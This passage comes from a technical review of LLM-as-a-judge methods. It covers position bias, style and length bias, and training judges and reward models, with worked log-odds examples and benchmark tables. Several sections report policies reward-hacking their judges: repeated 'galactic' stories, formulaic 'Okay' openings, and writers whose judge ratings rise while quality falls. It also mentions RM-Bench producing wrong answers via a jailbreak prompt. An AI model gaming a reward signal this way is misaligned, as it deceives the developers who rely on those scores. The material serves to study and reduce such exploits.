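| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.3 | 0.376 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.1 | 0.435 |
| GPT-5.4 | 8.3 | 0.457 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9.4 | 0.486 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.5 | 0.437 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 19.2 | 0.406 |

Norman and colleagues predicted that three reasoning models, GPT-5.4, DeepSeek V3.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, would all be within 5 points, but only Gemini 3.1 Pro was. Low position bias doesn't necessarily make a model a good judge. GPT-5.4-mini had little position bias but the lowest agreement with people of all 21 judges, while DeepSeek V3.2 had a lot of bias and some of the highest agreement.

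Asking a judge the same question again doesn't reveal the bias either. Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash had the worst position bias in the study, but their test–retest reliability was above 0.95. Every judge ran at a temperature of 0, which makes repeated answers likely to match, whether or not position bias caused them.

A judge's position bias on one task may not carry over to another. *BayesJudge* (2026) estimated position bias on SummEval, a set of rated summaries. Claude Haiku 4.5 was only mildly biased on MT-Bench but strongly favoured the second position on SummEval. Of the 908 pairs in which order affected its verdicts, it chose the second position both times in 794 and the first position both times in one. GPT-4o-mini also favoured the second position on SummEval, but in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) it gave most of its votes to the response shown first on 21 of 29 questions. That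 count is evidence of bias only if the better response was equally likely to be in either position.

Small models can be much less consistent. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) measured how often three judges gave contradictory verdicts when the two responses were swapped, using 1,120 pairs. Choosing at random would give a rate of 50%. The rate was 25.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 44.4% for a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters and 76.2% for Llama 3 with 8 billion.

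### Why close comparisons suffer most

Suppose the judge gives the first position a fixed bonus $b$, measured in log-odds, and response X has a true advantage $d$ over response Y. The log-odds that X wins are then

$$d + b \ \text{ when X comes first}, \qquad d - b \ \text{ when Y comes first}$$

The more likely winner changes with the order only if $b$ is larger than the gap between the responses. With a bonus of 0.8, this happens whenever the better response's true chance of winning is below 69%. If the true chance is 95%, the bonus moves it only to 98% in one order and 90% in the other.

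The early measurements fit this account. When GPT-4 compared GPT-3.5 with the much weaker LLaMA-13B, 98.8% of its verdicts stayed the same after the answers were swapped, but only 67.5% did when it compared GPT-3.5 with Claude v1. Consistency also varied by subject: it was 86% on mathematics, 42% on writing and 36% on the humanities. Consistent verdicts on mathematics could still be wrong, because the judge might make the same error in both orders.

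*Judging the Judges* reports that the quality gap strongly affects consistency but text length barely does. The first result partly follows from how the researchers measured the gap. They calculated it from the judge's own win rates and counted a pair with conflicting verdicts as half a win for each side. A judge that contradicted itself on every pair would produce a gap of zero, however different the answers were. The MT-Bench comparison of model pairs doesn't depend on this calculation.

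Developers also learn the most from close comparisons. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the information one verdict gives about the difference between two scores is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is one response's chance of winning. This is 0.25 when the responses are equal and about 0.048 when one has a 95% chance of winning. Using a middling anchor or an opponent near the policy's own level produces more close comparisons, which exposes the results to more position bias.

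### Averaging the two orders

Suppose the piano story has a true advantage of 0.3 over the locksmith story, and the judge gives the first position a bonus of 0.8. The piano story's log-odds are 1.1 when it comes first and −0.5 when it comes second:

| | Log-odds | Chance that the piano story wins |
|---|---|---|
| Piano story first | 0.3 + 0.8 = 1.1 | 0.75 |
| Piano story second | 0.3 − 0.8 = −0.5 | 0.38 |
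| Average of the log-odds | 0.3 | 0.574 |
| Average of the probabilities | | 0.564 |

Averaging the log-odds gives the true advantage exactly, because $(d + b)$ and $(d - b)$ add up to $2d$. It also removes any preference for the label "A", as long as that label always goes to the first response. Averaging the probabilities gives a result slightly too close to 0.5, because the logistic curve flattens towards its ends.

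The difference is small here but grows with the bias. With a true advantage of 2 and a bonus of 3, the probabilities in the two orders are 0.993 and 0.269. Their average is 0.63, but the true probability is 0.88. Either method still picks the better response as the winner, but accuracy matters for the acceptability test because it compares the probability with a cut-off.

With the earlier cut-off of 0.18, the crow story passed and the dull story failed, but a first-place bonus of 0.8 can reverse both results. If the crow story comes second, its chance of beating the piano story drops from 0.31 to 0.17 and it fails. If the dull story comes first, its chance rises from 0.12 to 0.23 and it passes.

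A developer who knows the bonus can avoid the second call to the judge by always putting the new story first and raising the cut-off to σ(−1.5 + 0.8), or 0.33. This works only if the bonus is the same for every prompt, which is unlikely because its direction changes between tasks.

### When the bonus depends on the response

Averaging doesn't require the bonus to be the same for every prompt. A judge could favour the first story and the second legal letter, and each bonus would still cancel within its own pair. The correction fails if the bonus depends on which response is in first place. If X gains $b_X$ from coming first and Y gains $b_Y$, the average of the two log-odds is

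$$\frac{(d + b_X) + (d - b_Y)}{2} = d + \frac{b_X - b_Y}{2}$$

Suppose the piano story gains 0.2 in log-odds from coming first, while the locksmith story gains 1.4, perhaps because its opening sentence makes a stronger first impression. The piano story's log-odds of winning are then 0.5 when it comes first and −1.1 when it comes second, which average −0.3. Its corrected chance of winning is 0.43, so the locksmith story appears better even though it is worse.

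No one could detect this from the two verdicts alone, because two measurements can't determine the three unknowns $d$, $b_X$ and $b_Y$. Human labels across many pairs could reveal it. Swapping also has no effect on a preference that stays with a response in either position, such as a preference for longer answers.

Reasoning also makes the average less dependable by pushing each probability towards 0 or 1. Wang and colleagues compared judgements of the same pair in the two orders. The mean squared difference between them was always smaller without reasoning, even when the mean absolute difference was larger. Squaring gives most weight to the biggest differences, so judging without reasoning produced fewer extreme reversals. A probability of 0.9999 has log-odds of about 9 and could outweigh a moderate verdict in the other order, so developers averaging log-odds should first average the judgements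 from several reasoning traces within each order.

### Ties, discarded pairs and random order

Many developers see only the judge's verdict, not its probability. Zheng and colleagues recommend calling the judge twice, with the order of the responses swapped, and declaring a win only if the same response wins both times, and a tie otherwise. This is still current practice. For example, *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) uses the rule with GPT-5.1 as the judge.

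The rule doubles the number of calls and can hide real differences. In the example, a judge that always names the more likely winner would choose the piano story in one order and the locksmith story in the other. Every repeat of the comparison would end in a tie, so the results would never show the true advantage of 0.3.

Assigning the order at random takes only one call per pair. Over many pairs, neither side gains from its position, so random ordering can work for ranking models. Each verdict remains as biased as before, which matters more in training, where one verdict may decide whether a response is rewarded. Of the training systems in the previous section, *Writing-RL* uses a single fixed order and *Writing-Zero* trains its judge to be balanced.

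A developer who is choosing training pairs can discard those with conflicting verdicts. If the judge draws its two verdicts independently from the probabilities in the example, the piano story wins both 28% of the time and the locksmith story wins both 16% of the time. The verdicts conflict in the other 56%. Among the pairs that remain, the odds of the two verdicts multiply:

$$\frac{P(\text{X wins both})}{P(\text{Y wins both})} = e^{d+b} \times e^{d-b} = e^{2d}$$

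The bonus disappears and the advantage doubles, so the piano story wins 65% of the retained pairs, compared with a true chance of 57%. The filter also discards more than half the pairs. It would discard only about 12% if the true chance were 95%, so it skews the training data towards easy comparisons.

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, use this kind of filter to train story-writing policies. The policy writes two responses to each prompt, and the judge compares them in both orders. Each verdict counts as a vote for one response, and the trainer discards the pair if the votes cancel. An unreadable verdict counts as zero, so a single valid verdict can keep a pair in the training data. Even a strict filter would leave some biased pairs, since a judge may favour the same response twice for reasons unrelated to its quality.

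### Training a judge on swapped pairs

Examples in the prompt can make a judge more consistent. When Zheng and colleagues added three sample judgements, GPT-4's consistency rose from 65.0% to 77.5%, but the longer prompts cost four times as much. The same examples moved GPT-3.5's bias from the first position to the second.

Zhu, Wang and Wang (2023), in *JudgeLM*, tried to correct the bias during training instead. They describe judging each pair twice, and calling it a tie when the verdicts conflict, as a compromise that doubles the computation without making the judge more reliable. To make their training data, they paired answers from 11 language models, including some reference answers, and had GPT-4 score each pair and explain its scores. They then trained judges with 7, 13 and 33 billion parameters on up to 100,000 of these judgements.

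Swap augmentation adds copies of the training examples with the answers and their scores exchanged. With 3,500 original examples, it raised the 7-billion-parameter judge's consistency from 73.5% to 78.9%. The share of pairs in which the judge favoured the first position fell from 19.8% to 15.3%. Agreement with GPT-4 barely rose, from 75.9% to 76.5%. Training on 10,000 examples without swapping gave nearly the same consistency (78.3%) and better agreement with GPT-4 (78.9%), but the extra examples required new GPT-4 judgements, which swapping avoids.

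Swapped copies also preserve GPT-4's mistakes. If GPT-4 preferred an answer only because it came first, the copy trains the new judge to prefer that answer in second place too, so the judge becomes consistent about a verdict that wasn't based on quality. The largest JudgeLM was more consistent than GPT-4, at 91.4% compared with 85.8%, but this doesn't mean that its verdicts were better.

Zhu and colleagues also trained the small judge with and without reference answers and tested each version both ways, without swap augmentation:

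| Training | Testing | Agreement with GPT-4 (%) | Consistency (%) | Favoured first position (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No references | No references | 75.9 | 73.5 | 19.8 |
| No references | References | 73.1 | 67.8 | 29.4 |
| References | No references | 75.7 | 73.4 | 20.9 |
| References | References | 80.2 | 81.2 | 11.6 |
| Mixed | No references | 76.9 | 77.1 | 17.3 |
| Mixed | References | 80.4 | 81.2 | 11.5 |

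A reference reduced position bias in a judge trained to use one but increased it in a judge without that training. Adding references also lowered the consistency of other models, from 68.9% to 62.9% for GPT-3.5 and from 74.8% to 55.4% for PandaLM, an earlier trained judge. A developer who adds a reference to an existing judge's prompt should therefore measure its position bias again.

For the mixed version, the researchers randomly replaced some training examples that had references with the same examples without them. This method, "reference drop", produced one judge that worked about as well as the best specialised version in either setting. With all their methods and the full training data, references raised agreement by 3.0 points for the smallest judge and 0.3 for the largest. GPT-4 had often judged the same pair differently when it saw a reference, so these gains may partly reflect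 a change in the labels. The pattern still resembles the RefEval results, where weak judges gained most.

*FairJudge* (Yang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) later built on the same idea, starting from JudgeLM-style records and using DPO to train a judge to ignore changes in order, length and format. Removing the DPO stage lowered agreement with people on one test set from 76.8% to 75.7%, although agreement doesn't directly measure position bias.

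Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ConsistRM*, train a judge without human labels by rewarding verdicts that match a consensus of its current and earlier ones. They also tested it under a stricter rule, which counts a verdict as correct only if it is right in both orders:

| Qwen3-4B judge | RewardBench, usual score | RewardBench, right in both orders | JudgeBench, right in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
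| No further training | 78.6 | 69.7 | 50.0 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 80.0 | 71.4 | 51.1 |
| *ConsistRM* | 80.3 | 74.2 | 56.1 |

*ConsistRM* beat ordinary reinforcement learning by only 0.3 points on the usual RewardBench score, but by 2.8 points under the stricter rule. This side effect is surprising because the rewards compare verdicts across training rounds, not across the two answer orders.

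### A consistency bonus that cancelled out

Raychev and colleagues trained their reasoning judges with GRPO on both orders of each pair and found that a bonus for agreeing across the two orders had almost no effect. For each order, the judge wrote eight judgements, and each correct one earned a reward of 1. If the majority was correct in both orders, every correct judgement earned an extra 1.

Let $a_i$ be 1 if judgement $i$ is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The reward is then $r_i = c\,a_i$, where $c$ is 2 if the pair earned the bonus and 1 if it didn't. All the judgements in a group share the same $c$, so the group's mean and standard deviation are also multiplied by $c$. GRPO's advantage becomes

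$$A_i = \frac{c\,a_i - c\,\bar{a}}{c\,s} = \frac{a_i - \bar{a}}{s}$$

where $\bar{a}$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the $a_i$. The bonus cancels. If six of the eight judgements are correct, each correct one has an advantage of 0.58 and each wrong one −1.73, whether the correct ones earned 1 or 2. In practice, GRPO adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, which leaves a negligible trace of the bonus.

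Normalising both orders as one group of 16 wouldn't help, because the two orders of a pair either both get the bonus or both miss it, so they share the same $c$. Normalisation wouldn't remove a weight applied after it, such as the one *Writing-Zero* puts on its judge's correct verdicts.

The judges could still learn to be consistent without the bonus, because the training set contained both orders of each pair with the same response marked as better. A judge that relied on position would get one of the two orders wrong and lose the ordinary accuracy reward for it.

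## Style preference in judges and in the people they imitate

If a judge gives the locksmith story extra credit for a bold title and a closing paragraph on its themes, swapping the order of the stories won't remove that credit.

Style is sometimes part of the task. The lost-key prompt asks for two sentences, so length is a requirement, and the user panicking about a presentation needs a kind tone as well as sound advice. *Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) separates the qualities that matter for the task from all other attributes of a response. A judge is biased if changing those other attributes systematically changes its verdicts when the task-related quality stays fixed.

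Style is hard to separate from quality in fiction. Much of the piano story's quality comes from a concrete detail, the hem of the dress. But a judge that rewards concrete details wherever they appear will also reward invented statistics in a factual answer.

### Labels that contain the bias

People favour length and formatting too. According to *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, AlpacaEval's developers at first did not control for either because human annotators had shown similar biases in the data they analysed. A judge trained on people's choices can learn this preference, and testing the judge on more choices by the same people won't reveal it.

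Suppose an elaborate answer is slightly worse in content than a plain one, by 0.5 in log-odds. On content alone, it would win σ(−0.5), or 38%, of comparisons. If annotators' preference for its style adds 0.9, the log-odds become 0.4 and it wins 60%. A judge that gave it a verdict probability of 0.60 would be perfectly calibrated to these annotators and would side with the majority of them, but it would prefer the worse answer.

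A style preference matters more in training than in a single comparison. People who like a tidy list don't usually want every answer to be one, but rewarding a policy for lists can lead it to use them in every answer.

### RM-Bench and its hard condition

Measuring style preference requires pairs in which one answer is known to be better and style varies independently of quality. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) contains such pairs for about 1,300 prompts in chat, mathematics, code and safety. For chat, GPT-4o wrote a correct answer and then, under a jailbreak prompt, a version with factual errors, and people checked both. For mathematics and code, the researchers sampled several GPT-4o answers and kept one that passed an automatic check and one that failed. Because the same model wrote both answers in most pairs, a judge could rarely pick the better answer by recognising the stronger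 model.

GPT-4o also rewrote every answer, so that each existed in a concise version, a detailed plain-text version and a detailed version with Markdown formatting such as headings and lists. The benchmark compares each correct version with each wrong one:

| | Wrong, concise | Wrong, detailed | Wrong, Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Correct, concise** | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| **Correct, detailed** | Easy | Normal | Hard |
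| **Correct, Markdown** | Easy | Easy | Normal |

In the hard condition, the wrong answer is always the more elaborate one. One example is a question about Schrödinger's cat. A reward model gave the correct one-sentence answer 4.48. Changing "superposition" to "entanglement" made the answer wrong but lowered its score only to 4.47. Adding a clause about the paradoxes of quantum mechanics to the wrong answer raised its score to 4.66.

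These are the 2024 results for four of the nearly 40 models tested, as percentages of pairs judged correctly:

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 | 70.1 |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0 | 71.4 | 56.1 | 69.5 |
| BTRM-Qwen2-7B | 90.7 | 69.7 | 34.5 | 64.9 |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5 | 67.6 | 69.4 | 64.8 |

Skywork, the model with the best overall average, had a hard score of 46.6%, below the 50% that guessing would give. The paper's abstract presents this one model's score as the average performance of leading models under style interference.

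A rough calculation separates Skywork's sensitivity to content from its style preference. If correct content adds $d$ to the log-odds that Skywork picks an answer, and the more elaborate style adds $s$, then the log-odds of a correct pick should be $d + s$ in the easy condition and $d - s$ in the hard one. Accuracies of 89.0% and 46.6% correspond to log-odds of 2.09 and −0.14, so $d$ is about 0.98 and $s$ about 1.11, which means the elaborate style counted slightly more than correct content. These values predict 73% accuracy in the normal condition, close to the actual 74.7%, although real pairs differ too much for a single $d$ and $s$ to describe them all.

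SOLAR did better in the hard condition than in the easy one. It seems to have favoured plain answers, which is also a style preference. A high score in the hard condition is therefore weak evidence on its own that a judge ignores style, and the gap between the easy and hard scores is more informative.

Later scores are higher. RightDiff, a generative reward model that Chen, Huang and colleagues introduced in *RIGHTDIFF* (2026), averages 76.1%. It scored 15.3 points higher than Skywork did in 2024 in mathematics and 8.7 higher in code, but only 3.6 higher in chat and 3.3 lower in safety. The paper breaks down its main results by subject, not by style, so much of the improvement may come from better mathematics. *RIGHTDIFF* calls the result state of the art, but the proprietary judges in its comparison date from 2024, and the comparison omits the newer Skywork-Reward-V2.

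### Length-controlled win rates

AlpacaEval's developers tried to remove the effect of length after the judge had given its verdicts. They fitted a logistic regression to the judge's preferences between a model $m$ and the anchor $b$ on each instruction $x$:

$$P(m \succ b \mid x) = \sigma\Big(\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi \tanh\frac{\Delta}{s_\Delta} + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\gamma_x\Big)$$

The $\theta$ terms are the two models' general strength, $\gamma_x$ is the difficulty of the instruction, and the $\psi$ terms are the models' sensitivity to that difficulty. $\Delta$ is the difference in length between the two responses, and $s_\Delta$ is the standard deviation of that difference. Because tanh flattens out, extra length brings diminishing returns. If $\phi$ is 1.18, a response one standard deviation longer gains 0.90, and a response two standard deviations longer gains 1.14.

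The length-controlled win rate is the average prediction with the length term set to zero. It estimates how often the model would win if its responses were as long as the anchor's. In the earlier example, removing the 0.9 lowers the elaborate answer's chance of winning from 60% back to 38%.

To test the adjustment, the developers told models to be concise or to give as much detail as possible. GPT-4 Turbo's raw win rate against its own standard answers ranged from 22.9% when concise to 64.3% when verbose. The adjustment narrowed that range to between 41.9% and 51.6%. Other models remained more sensitive to the instructions. Claude 2.1's range, for example, shrank only from 15.2 points to 12.1.

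One objection to adjusting for length is that a longer answer can be better because of what it adds. If an answer wins because it includes a safety warning that the other omits, the regression may attribute part of the win to length and remove it. Across 38 models, however, the adjustment raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena's human votes from 0.94 to 0.98, although the improvement could be due to chance (p = 0.07). The paper concedes that voters may also focus on surface features. If they do, removing all credit for length should have lowered agreement with them. Agreement rose instead, which suggests that the judge favored longer answers more than the voters did.

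*Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) instead proposes stating the desired length in the prompt. Many requests leave the expected length undefined, so no one can say whether a long answer is thorough or padded. A stated limit removes that ambiguity, as "two-sentence" does for the lost-key story. In the paper's experiments, changing only the requested length moved one model's length-controlled win rate from 23% to 29%. Some of that change may reflect real quality, since a very short answer can leave out something useful.

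### Twelve biases in one benchmark

Length is only one of the attributes that can sway a judge. Zhou and colleagues built JudgeBiasBench, published in March 2026, to test 12 of them. They started with pairs of responses that people had labelled. For each stylistic bias, they used Gemini 2.0 Flash to remove a feature, such as confident wording, from the better response and add it to the worse one. They kept the rewritten pairs where Gemini 2.5 Pro's judgment still matched the original label.

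The score is the share of a judge's correct verdicts that become wrong after the rewriting:

| Judge | Length (%) | Formatting (%) | Confident tone (%) | Citations (%) | All biases tested (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.2 | 22.1 | 5.9 | 3.1 | 10.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 15.5 | 20.4 | 6.3 | 3.6 | 11.4 |
| o4-mini | 30.5 | 13.7 | 10.3 | 5.6 | 12.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 41.2 | 22.4 | 17.7 | 12.9 | 22.2 |
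| Prometheus 2 (7B) | 51.2 | 53.2 | 68.4 | 62.5 | 42.4 |

Prometheus 2, a specialised judge, did much worse than the general-purpose models. The Skywork model scores each response separately, so its overall figure covers only nine biases. None of these judges is recent. The rates probably overstate the bias somewhat, because a close verdict could change after any rewriting and the benchmark has no neutral rewrite for comparison. Shortening the better response may also remove something of value, even if Gemini still prefers the shortened version.

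*Reward Auditor* tests a judge's confidence, so it can detect effects too weak to change which response wins. If new formatting lowers a judge's probability for the better response from 0.9 to 0.6, that response still wins and JudgeBiasBench records no bias.

Zhou and colleagues also trained judges on wrong answers that GPT-4o had written to look attractive. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge, the rate of changed verdicts fell to 10.8%, compared with 20.7% after the same training without those answers. However, its scores also dropped by 0.7 points on RewardBench, 2.5 on RM-Bench and 3.7 on JudgeBench.

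The judge's accuracy suggests that the training overcorrected. It was right on 72.1% of the original pairs and 77.4% of the rewritten ones, which were meant to be harder. In the rewritten pairs, the worse response always has the stylistic feature, so a judge can score well by penalizing it. Such a judge would mark down a good answer for sounding confident. A fairer test would also include pairs in which the better response has the feature.

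### Supervising the grounds of a verdict

A judge can pick the right response for the wrong reason. If longer answers are usually better in the training data, a judge that simply picks the longer one will often be rewarded, and it can still write a plausible explanation for its choice. RightDiff and STEP-GRM, two systems with the same first author, try to prevent this by supervising what the judge writes before its verdict.

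RightDiff first lists the differences between the two responses and labels each one material or immaterial. Length and decorative formatting count as immaterial unless the prompt asks for them. The judge then turns the material differences into criteria, applies each criterion to both responses and names a winner. To create training examples, a larger Qwen model wrote the criteria from the list of differences without seeing the responses, so that it couldn't tailor the criteria to favour one response.

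Reinforcement learning then compares the judge's differences and criteria with a reference list of $K$ items taken from those examples:

$$R = \mathbf{1}[\text{correct winner}] \times \frac{1}{K}\sum_{\text{matches}} s_{ij}$$

Here $s_{ij}$ is a score from 0 to 1 for how well claim $i$ matches reference item $j$. Each claim can match only one item, and only the first $K$ claims count. With four reference items and match scores of 1, 0.8, 0.2 and 0, a correct verdict gets 0.5. A wrong verdict gets 0 regardless of the match scores.

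Chen and colleagues compared several versions of the 8-billion-parameter judge:

| Training | RewardBench (%) | RM-Bench (%) | Correct verdicts on wrong grounds (%) | Differences listed per pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating the examples only | 84.2 | 73.5 | 11.5 | 3.2 |
| Then rewarding only the correct winner | 85.4 | 71.8 | 21.6 | 2.5 |
| Then RightDiff's reward without the limit on claims | 85.8 | 75.2 | 6.8 | 8.1 |
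| Then RightDiff's full reward | 86.1 | 76.1 | 5.1 | 3.3 |

Training a judge by rewarding it only for picking the correct winner raised its score on RewardBench but lowered it on RM-Bench, where style is a less reliable guide to which answer is better. It also nearly doubled the share of correct verdicts that weren't based on the reference evidence. Testing on RewardBench alone would have missed both problems.

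The claim that RightDiff resists length shortcuts in training has weaker support. After DPO on pairs chosen by the 8-billion-parameter judge, a Qwen policy's raw win rate on AlpacaEval rose by 13.6 points, from 33.5% to 47.1%. Its length-controlled win rate rose by only 6.3 points, from 36.2% to 42.5%. That was the highest length-controlled rate in the comparison, but much of the raw gain was due to longer answers, as estimated by the regression that controls for length.

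*Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents STEP-GRM, which checks the judge's verdict on each criterion. A separate model, frozen during training, reads the two responses and one criterion, then picks the response that does better on that criterion or calls a tie. It never reads the judge's final choice. The judge earns reward both for agreeing with this model and for naming the correct winner, so it loses reward if it rates its preferred response better on every criterion without support. During training, a version of the judge that can read a good set of criteria also guides the version that can't.

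On pairs with written human feedback, training on the winner alone improved the judge's final verdicts but lowered the accuracy of its criterion-level verdicts from 58.6% to 54.3%. The extra supervision in STEP-GRM raised criterion-level accuracy to 65.8%. It improved final verdicts much less, to 76.7% accuracy from 74.9% with training on the winner alone. On RM-Bench, the 8-billion-parameter version of STEP-GRM scored 75.7%, about the same as RightDiff.

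### Penalties for exploits as they appear

Both systems fix the judge before policy training begins, but a policy may find flaws that no one anticipated. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, describe Dynalize, which adds penalties during training. Every five steps, the language model GLM 5.2 reads 32 of the policy's responses with their scores. It looks for bad habits among the high-scoring ones and can add one new penalty. A smaller model checks every later response for the listed habits, and each one found costs half a point:

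$$r = r_{\text{RM}} - 0.5 \times (\text{number of penalties triggered})$$

A penalty stays on the list until none of the sampled responses triggers it.

The researchers tested this on story writing and on replies to patients in counselling. They used Bradley–Terry reward models, which output a number, but the same subtraction would work with a score from a generative judge. They measured quality with separate benchmarks, MindEval for counselling (scored from 1 to 6) and EQ-Bench for stories (0 to 100). In the table, "end" is the average over the last quarter of training.

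| Training | Counselling, best | Counselling, end | Stories, best | Stories, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 3.69 | 3.39 | 58.9 | 56.0 |
| With Dynalize | 3.92 | 3.84 | 62.1 | 60.8 |

Without penalties, the reward model's score kept rising while the benchmark scores fell. By the end, almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt, and about 60% of counselling replies began with "Okay". GLM 5.2 wrote 15 penalties for the stories, including ones for circular, pseudo-profound dialogue, plot repeated as padding, and overlong sentimental epilogues.

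Under GRPO, a penalty for a habit works only while some stories in a group still avoid it, so the penalty has to be introduced before the habit becomes universal. If all 16 stories in a group escalate to cosmic stakes and each loses half a point for it, the group's average also falls by half a point and the advantages don't change.

Some penalties could also reject acceptable answers. One applies to stories that use the world as a metaphor for human emotion, an ordinary literary device. Baldo and colleagues acknowledge that a habit may be harmless in one response and a problem only when it spreads to most of them. But the model that applies the penalties reads one response at a time, so it penalises such a story equally whether the habit is rare or widespread.

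Correcting the reward model itself didn't solve the problem. The researchers made about 15,000 new pairs from the counselling exploits, added them to the original 30,000 and retrained the model. Its accuracy rose only from 78.48% to 78.61%. When they trained a policy with the new version, the benchmark score again rose and then fell, and most of the exploits were different from the earlier ones.

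### The style of the reference answer

A reference answer's style affects every comparison with it. If a judge adds 0.9 in log-odds for a title and a paragraph of commentary, this bonus can reverse the results of the acceptability test, much as a first-place bonus can. With the piano story as the reference, the dull story would pass if it alone had these extras, and the crow story would fail if the reference alone had them.

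The style bonus cancels out if the response and the reference have the same style. RM-Bench offers some support for matching styles, since the Skywork reward model chose the correct answer 74.7% of the time when both answers had the same style, and 46.6% when the wrong one was more elaborate. A developer could have a model rewrite a factual reference to match the length and format of each response. This would be a poor idea for fiction, because rewriting changes the work.

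When a reference serves as an example, a short one can show the judge that a short answer is enough. RefEval's instruction to discourage content beyond the reference also favors short answers. However, the judge may also learn to reward responses that match the reference's writing style. Neither RM-Bench nor JudgeBiasBench includes references, so neither shows which effect is stronger. Running RM-Bench's pairs with a concise reference, an elaborate one and none would test this.

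The risk is greater if the judge already favours answers from its own developer's models. This bias isn't among the 12 in JudgeBiasBench, and it is hard to measure because the answers the judge prefers may be better. A fair test needs pairs of answers that people rate as equally good, and judges from several developers to compare them.

In the Dynalize experiments, GLM 5.2 both wrote the penalties and scored the benchmarks, so the policy might simply have learned to produce what GLM scores highly. As a partial check, the researchers had Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash score the same counselling conversations. Dynalize's advantage at the end of training was 0.45 points with GLM as the judge, 0.46 with Kimi and 0.64 with DeepSeek, so the gain doesn't depend on GLM's preferences. Only GLM judged the stories, so their improvement is less certain.

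## Accurate judges that train weaker writers: a scaling experiment

In an experiment by Raychev and colleagues, judges with higher static accuracy usually trained worse story writers. Static accuracy is how often a judge agrees with the labels on a fixed set of response pairs, and a developer choosing between two judges would normally pick the one that scores higher on it.

### From Reddit votes to story writers

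The LitBench dataset pairs stories that Reddit users wrote for the same prompt and treats the one with more votes as better. Raychev and colleagues trained a Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters on 21,000 of these pairs to name the better story without reasoning first. On 1,000 other pairs, it agreed with the votes 79% of the time. They called this model "Gold" and used it to measure quality in the rest of the experiment.

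Gold then labelled about 21,800 pairs of human-written stories, which the researchers used to train judges with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. They made two judges at each size. The "answer-only" judge learned to output the verdict directly by imitating Gold's labels. The "thinking" judge wrote out its reasoning first, and GRPO rewarded it for reaching Gold's verdict. (Its extra reward for consistency across the two orders cancelled out, as explained earlier.)

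Finally, each judge trained a writer, a Qwen3 model with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. The writer produced two stories for each prompt, the judge chose one without seeing a reference answer, and DPO trained the writer to favour stories like the chosen one. The updated writer then wrote the next stories, which is why this method is called online DPO.

Every ten steps, the researchers saved a sample of the writer's stories. Gold compared these samples, and the results became Elo ratings, the scale used in chess. Elo is the Bradley–Terry model in different units:

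$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(R_A - R_B)/400}}$$

A lead of 100 points gives a 64% chance of winning, and a lead of 200 gives 76%. Ratings from separate sets of comparisons have different zero points, so only ratings within one set are comparable.

### Seven of eight settings

The thinking judges had higher static accuracy at every size. GRPO raised the 4-billion-parameter thinking judge's agreement with Gold from 60.0% to 83.2%. Imitating a larger model's reasoning raised it only to 64.7%.

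The answer-only judges nevertheless trained the writers with the higher peak ratings in seven of eight matched settings:

| Writer's parameters | Judge's parameters | Answer-only lead at the peak (Elo) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 4 billion | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7 billion | 4 billion | 113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4 billion | 0.6 billion | 41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4 billion | 1.7 billion | 145 | 104 to 239 |
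| 4 billion | 4 billion | 135 | 49 to 241 |
| 4 billion | 8 billion | 41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4 billion | 14 billion | 269 | 128 to 488 |
| 8 billion | 4 billion | 302 | 158 to 573 |

The average lead of 126 points means Gold would choose the answer-only judge's writer about 67% of the time. Five of the eight intervals lie entirely above zero. The intervals reflect uncertainty about the stored comparisons but not variation between training runs, and each curve comes from a single run.

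In a separate set of comparisons, the writers and judges all had 4 billion parameters. Gold's rating peaked at 803 for the thinking judge's writer and at 961 for the answer-only judge's. The thinking judge's writer then fell to 501 by step 460, while its own judge's rating of it rose from 1,808 at the peak to 1,971. By Gold's measure, this was reward hacking. Gold would prefer the writer's stories from its peak to those from step 460 about 85% of the time.

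A writer trained by an untrained thinking judge trailed it by 414 to 577 at step 450 but had overtaken it by step 460, with a rating of 542. Single readings are therefore not very reliable, and averages are more informative. Across the eight settings, ratings fell from their peak to the finish by an average of 60 points with answer-only judges and 130 with thinking judges.

The highly rated stories were repetitive. At its peak, the 4-billion-parameter writer trained by the answer-only judge of the same size opened 94% of its stories with the same line. Gold reads one pair at a time, so it could not detect this repetition across prompts, but a reader who asked for several stories about a lost key would notice it at once.

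### Larger judges and earlier checkpoints

Larger judges generally trained better writers, even when the judge was already larger than the writer. For a 4-billion-parameter writer, the average of the five best ratings was 1,467 with an answer-only judge of the same size, 1,513 with an 8-billion-parameter judge and 1,630 with a 14-billion-parameter judge. These ratings come from the larger set of comparisons, so they are not on the same scale as 961. The trend was less steady with thinking judges, where the average was 1,488 at 8 billion parameters and 1,437 at 14 billion.

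With a 4-billion-parameter thinking judge, larger writers peaked sooner. The 4-billion-parameter writer peaked at about step 320 and the 8-billion-parameter writer at about step 130. A more capable writer may find the judge's weaknesses faster, but the experiment didn't test this explanation.

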